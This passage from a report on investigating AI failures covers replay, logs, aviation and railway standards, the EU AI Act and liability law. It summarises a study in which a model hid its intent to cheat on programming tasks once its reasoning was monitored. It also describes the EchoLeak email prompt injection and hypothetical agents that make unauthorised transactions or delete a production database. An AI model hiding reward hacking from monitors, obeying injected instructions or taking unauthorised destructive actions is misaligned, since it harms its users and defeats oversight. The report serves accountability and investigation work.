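- **Sampling.** A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random. If "delete" has a probability of 60 per cent and "archive" 40 per cent, two runs can easily differ.
- **Batching and arithmetic order.** A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions and so the rounding, as it did in the sabotaged digit classifiers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and all the later text may change too.
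- **Silent updates.** The provider may have replaced the model without telling its customers.

Recording the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices, makes sampling repeatable, but batching is harder to deal with. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a language model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and received 80 different answers. When they rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Thinking Machines has since reported that repeatable calculation adds an overhead of about 5 per cent to its training runs. Sable avoids the rounding problem completely because it uses whole numbers, whose sums are the same in any order.

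Most existing logs come from services without these precautions, so investigators usually have to rely on many replays. If the model requests a deletion in 1 per cent of runs, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 replays will include no such request. Failure to reproduce the event is therefore weak evidence that the log is false.

Varied replays can also show whether a gap in the record matters. If nobody logged the sampling settings, for example, the investigator can replay the event under each plausible setting, with and without the support ticket. Suppose the model requests the deletion in 12 to 18 per cent of runs under every setting when the ticket is present, and in none when it is removed. The conclusion that the ticket contributed then does not depend on the missing settings. These results describe how the model tends to behave in such circumstances, but they cannot establish which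 factor was decisive in the original run. If the provider has updated the model, they describe only the new version.

An investigator can also check a recorded answer without generating a new one. Solberg describes TOPLOC, a method in which the server stores short fingerprints of the model's intermediate values. Someone with the weights can later feed the recorded prompt and answer through the model and compare the values, allowing for small rounding differences. A match is statistical evidence that this model processed this text.

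### What each investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. *White-box* access includes the weights, training data and training records. *Grey-box* access includes the logs, prompts, retrieval store and tool calls, but not the model's internals. *Black-box* access includes only the model's inputs and outputs.

The paper illustrates the difference with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be a false document in the retrieval store, a hidden instruction in a prompt, a model update, weak permission checks, or poisoned fine-tuning data, meaning harmful examples that someone slipped into the model's later training.

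| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | white-box | the behaviour is linked to poisoned fine-tuning examples | high |
| Advice firm | grey-box | the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the permission checks ran as configured | medium |
| Regulator | black-box | the harmful behaviour is systematic, but its cause is unclear | low |

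The provider's "high" confidence may be overstated. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. A more convincing test would be to repeat the fine-tuning without the poisoned examples and see whether the new model still recommends the fraudulent product.

The provider also has an interest in the outcome. If it had blamed the firm's document instead, the regulator could not have checked that claim by examining the weights. The firm's replays would have helped, because they showed that the document alone was not enough. Two parties with different access and opposing interests can therefore test each other's claims, provided that each preserved its evidence in time.

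In the example, the regulator learns that the provider has already updated the model. Because the regulator has only transcripts and a version name, it cannot be sure that it is testing the model that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for *model-version attestation*, a dated and checkable link between the behaviour and the exact model, settings, retrieval store and serving conditions that produced it.

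A zero-knowledge proof could provide the link to the weights without giving them to the regulator, and signed hashes could cover the settings and documents. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes proving which version of a model is running as technically feasible, which would let an auditor confirm that it is the version outsiders evaluated. In the financial case, the regulator would then know which model to ask for. But the proof would be just as valid for a poisoned model as for a clean one, so someone would still have to examine the weights and the training data.

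### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the log may include it. Suppose the agent wrote, "The staging copy is full, so I will delete it to free up space," and then deleted the production database. A hash chain can show that nobody altered this sentence after the recorder stored it, but the reasoning in the sentence may not be what led the agent to delete the database.

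Training can make written reasoning misleading. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often said so in its reasoning. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. Someone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

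An investigator should therefore ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the text of the reasoning. Sardianos and colleagues go further and do not accept an agent's account of itself as evidence of cause. They treat the account as something to explain.

An investigator can still use the written reasoning to decide what to test. They could remove the disk-space warning from the prompt and replay the event several hundred times. If the agent deletes the database just as often, the warning was probably not the reason. They could also replace the sentence about the staging copy with "This is the production database" and let the model continue from there. If the model then stops requesting the deletion, it probably did confuse the two databases.

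## What do standards and laws require to be proved, recorded and disclosed?

The standards and laws that applied before a failure often determine whether an investigator has a proof to recheck, and whether the company kept the prompts needed to replay an agent's run. Aviation, railways and the car industry have had such rules for decades. Most rules for AI are new, and some of the most useful ones do not apply yet.

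### Aircraft and railway software

DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the usual route to approval for aircraft software. It sorts software by the worst consequence of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, level D 26 and level E none.

Many of the objectives concern traceability, the links between what engineers wanted and what they built. For a filter like the one Airbus used against false angle-of-attack values, the chain might look like this:

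1. *System requirement:* a false value must not make the aircraft pitch down.
2. *High-level software requirement:* after a sudden jump, use the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. *Low-level requirement:* start a timer when one unit's value differs from the others by more than a set amount.
4. *Code:* the lines that start the timer and hold the old value.
5. *Tests:* cases for each requirement, with their results.

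Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement, so that they can find unfinished requirements and code that needs an explanation. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "brake if the gap is short and the car is moving", three tests are enough: one in which both conditions hold, one in which only the gap is short, and one in which only the car is moving.

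An investigator who has found the faulty line of code can follow the links back to what it was meant to do, but can't use them to find a requirement that nobody wrote, such as one about two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

DO-333, a supplement from the same year, lets a manufacturer replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. The manufacturer must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, show that its method never reports a false property as true, and justify every assumption. The last requirement is valuable after an accident because the certification file will already contain the list of assumptions needed for the elimination argument.

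A proof doesn't run the code, so it cannot show which parts of the code the tests reached. DO-333 instead requires evidence that the requirements are complete, that data does not flow where it shouldn't, and that no code lacks a purpose. If the proof concerns the source code, the manufacturer also has to show that the compiler preserved the proved property. The manufacturer must still run some tests on the real processor. The supplement sets conditions for proofs but does not require any. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs on the A380 before DO-333 existed.

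Railway rules encourage formal methods more strongly. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software that EN 50716 replaced in 2023, classed them as "highly recommended" for its two most critical safety levels. A company could still get approval without a proof, but it had to record why it had used another method. The driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 with about 86,000 lines of safety code that engineers had derived from proved models.

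Security certification comes closest to requiring formal proof. At EAL7, the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, a developer must specify part of the design formally and prove that its descriptions of the design are consistent with each other. But the developer or its customer usually chooses the level, and few products attempt EAL7.

### Access to the evidence

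Under Annex 13, the state where an aircraft crashed normally runs the investigation, and its investigators have unhampered access to the wreckage and all relevant material, including the flight recorders. The states where the aircraft was designed and built may each appoint a representative, who can bring the manufacturer's engineers as advisers. Annex 13 also restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings and witness statements outside the investigation, so that people keep talking to investigators.

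*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States. It finds that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine are less likely to report. The US aviation regulator therefore lets NASA, which cannot punish airlines, run its voluntary reporting system. The National Transportation Safety Board also has no regulatory power, and Wei and Heim count this among the reasons companies cooperate with it.

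### Standards for learned components

DO-178C's links do not work for a neural network, because no particular weight implements a particular requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes *learning assurance* instead. Its 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people or shares a task with them. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate and derive requirements for the training data from them. They then show that the data cover those conditions and that the trained network performs well on new data. An investigator could at least compare the conditions on the day of the accident with those the developers had declared.

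EASA accepts formal methods as one possible kind of evidence about robustness. In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace tried these methods on a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical part will last. EASA published its first proposal for turning its guidance into rules in November 2025.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint group in 2019 to write ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for machine learning in aircraft. The drafts cover networks that developers train before entry into service and then freeze. Freezing would help investigators because the network in the wreckage would be the one that the authority approved.

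For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) calls for monitoring after release and a safety argument about the AI, supported by evidence on its data, training and tests. ISO 26262, the older standard for vehicle electronics, recommends formal verification of software units at the two highest of its four safety integrity levels. Neither standard requires a proof, and they probably could not require one for a neural network that processes camera images, because nobody can formally specify what a pedestrian looks like.

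### Logs and serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to automatically record events throughout their lifetime that are relevant to finding risks, monitoring after sale or supervising the system in use. The article lists minimum contents for these records only for remote biometric identification. They include the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match.

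Companies have to keep the logs for at least six months. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the Act prescribes no log fields for an agent's tool calls, memory writes or delegated tasks. An attacker who gradually plants false memories might also go unnoticed for longer than six months.

*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell the national authority if the system contributes to a serious incident. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

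The standard of evidence is therefore far below proof. A provider that waited until it could show that its system was an actual cause would usually miss the deadline.

The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This is weaker than a duty to preserve evidence, since a provider could notify the authorities and replace the model the same day. The EU's AI Office can order companies to retain data and give access to their systems, under powers added by the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). These powers cover only the systems it supervises, chiefly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms.

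The same regulation postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were unfinished. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

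It is less clear when Article 73 starts to apply. The regulation did not postpone it, so read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert and Pustozerova and colleagues read it this way, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates. The later dates are probably more accurate in practice, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts most systems that reach the market before those rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

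Even then, the two articles leave out many of the systems an investigator might care about:

| System | Must it keep logs under Article 12? | Must the provider report under Article 73? |
|---|---|---|
| Model that decides on personal loans | from December 2027 | yes |
| Network that sets vancomycin doses | from August 2028 | only breaches of fundamental rights |
| Self-driving car | no | no |
| Agent that looks after a company's databases | probably not | probably not |

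An overdose would fall under the separate reporting rules for medical devices. Cars, aircraft and trains have their own safety laws, and the EU intends to add equivalent requirements to those laws. The 2026 regulation also moved machinery into this group. The database agent is outside the listed uses unless it runs something like a power grid.

### California and New York

Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions that had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

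Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use, but it doesn't have to include logs, prompts or weights.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report. Both states also require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which would let an investigator compare a company's conduct with its promises. Neither law would require a developer to report the loss of a car-rental company's database.

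None of these laws, in the EU or in either state, requires a formal proof of anything.

### What an investigator of an AI agent would get

Ezell and colleagues say an incident report should identify the exact model and system version, the settings and the tools, and include redacted logs. They say the developer should keep, and hand over on request, the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, a record of changes to each version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For a shopping agent, the tool's state could be the contents of the basket. Rerunning the event may also require access to the same model version in the same software environment.

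The public record of an AI failure can contain too little to explain it. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed this flaw, called EchoLeak, but outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a request from its user, or had recognised that they came from elsewhere and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues say that answering this would require the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and documents about the defences before and after the fix.

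Drawing on 23 experts, Pustozerova and colleagues propose that records of attacks like this one also include what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which agent delegated which task, and the messages the agents sent each other.

The AI Act covers part of the list for high-risk systems:

| Item | What the AI Act secures |
|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs and tool calls | logs of relevant events, without a list of fields |
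| The model's written reasoning | not named |
| Training data and methods | technical documentation |
| Version and changes | technical documentation, which the provider must keep up to date |
| State of each tool | not named |
| Access to the system | for authorities, under conditions |

According to the European Commission's *Recital 71*, the documentation must describe the algorithms, the data and the processes for training and testing. *Article 74* gives an authority access to source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system conforms with the Act, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient. These provisions don't give an injured person direct access to the documentation or the code.

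Keeping logs long enough is likely to be a problem for everything outside the Act. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Privacy is a good reason for such limits, but Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent handles money or other sensitive matters, even if nothing has gone wrong.

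### Who has to prove the defect?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives an injured person who sues a different way to get evidence. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but two of the directive's articles make this easier.

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

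Second, the case may be so complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulty even after disclosure. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the car with worn brakes from the earlier example injures the driver in front. If the manufacturer withholds the log, the car is presumed defective. If it discloses the log together with the proof of the car's distance rule, it can show that the rule did not cause the injury. But the product is the whole car, so the parties would then dispute the brakes, and the manufacturer may argue that the owner neglected them.

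A manufacturer escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but that would be hard to argue if a verifier could have found it quickly, as with the ACAS Xu prototype. However, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence such as a counterexample it found and ignored, which might tempt some manufacturers not to look for counterexamples.

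Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely for business, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. The company whose agent deleted its customer database would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing over someone's fault rather than a defective product. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a causal link between the fault and the system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, after the member states failed to agree.

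### A proof as evidence in court

In US federal courts, the party that calls an expert must show that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the facts. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges have asked whether others can test the method, whether experts have reviewed it and generally accept it, what standards govern it and how often it is wrong. In 2025 the federal rules committee proposed to apply a similar test to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert.

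A machine-checked proof does well on the first question, because the other side can run its own checker. The error rate is harder to establish. A party could cite a verifier's competition record, but that record counts only the false proofs that someone refuted, and even a perfect checker would not show how often the proof's assumptions are wrong. For example, only measurement can show how often brakes deliver 4 m/s² on wet roads, so a sensible judge would want evidence from an engineer as well as a logician.

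Courts have disagreed about whether **trade secrecy** can keep a program's source code from a defendant. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeal court let the maker of the DNA-analysis program TrueAllele withhold its source code from a murder defendant. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered access to the same program's code under a protective order. Proof certificates could ease such disputes, and a zero-knowledge proof could do so without revealing the program. The defendant should still see the specification and the assumptions. Even if TrueAllele's maker had proved that the code implements its statistical model, a defence expert might reasonably have wanted to challenge the model itself.

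Until 2000, a party relying on a computer record in an English court had to show that the machine had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission found it burdensome and of little use. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. That presumption helped to convict sub-postmasters whose branch accounts showed shortfalls in the Post Office's Horizon system. More than 900 sub-postmasters had convictions linked to Horizon. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts, and that the early version of the system was not remotely robust.

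The presumption is flawed because a machine can run without breaking down even when its program has errors. Horizon produced correct balances most of the time, so a witness could honestly say that it seemed to be working. To show otherwise, a sub-postmaster needed error records held by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested separating evidence that software generates, such as a calculated shortfall, from material that a device only records, such as photographs and text messages. An AI agent's log contains both, since it includes the recorded time of a tool call and the agent's generated summary of why it made the call.

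Replacing the presumption that computers work correctly with a demand for formal proof would exclude almost all computer evidence, because hardly any software has been formally proved. A group of lawyers and engineers that included Peter Ladkin proposed a more workable approach, in which the party relying on the system would first disclose the system's known errors, its change records and how it was managed, and the court would then decide whether to look further. If the Post Office had done this, the defence would at least have learned that Horizon had bugs.

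### Should the law require proofs?

The best candidates for a legal proof requirement are narrow properties of small programs. A legislator could require that an agent with access to medical records, payments or production databases act only through a permission check, and that its operator prove that the check blocks every action on a list of forbidden actions. LEANGUARD presents a check of this type with a proof, and AI has made such proofs much less work to write. The proof would cover a few hundred or a few thousand lines of code rather than the model. The requirement would also leave an investigator with a written policy, a list of assumptions and a log, even if the harm came from something the policy had not covered.

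A mandate would also make reluctant companies look for counterexamples. Logging duties don't require that search, because they produce evidence only after the system has run.

The main danger is that companies would prove whatever is easiest. An operator could satisfy the rule with an empty list of protected databases, much as the Nimrod's safety case satisfied its contract. Regulators would have to judge whether the list is adequate, which takes knowledge of the business rather than of logic. They would also need a technical standard for acceptable proofs, and the EU has struggled to finish even its ordinary AI standards on time. Small firms would find the cost hardest to bear, although they could buy a ready-made check and write only the list themselves.

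Companies might do more good by spending some of the money on records. A complete log helps with every kind of failure, including a wrong policy, a misread image or a manipulated employee, while a proof about deletions helps only with deletions. If a legislator has to choose between the two, logging should come first. A requirement to prove the safety of camera networks and language models as a whole would be premature, because companies could not meet it and would prove something weaker and call it safety.

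A less burdensome rule than either could require any company that advertises a system as formally verified, or relies on a proof in court, to disclose the theorem, its assumptions, the version it covers, the code it leaves out and the build log showing that the proof ran. Such a rule would have exposed libcrux's skipped modules before an outside firm looked for them.
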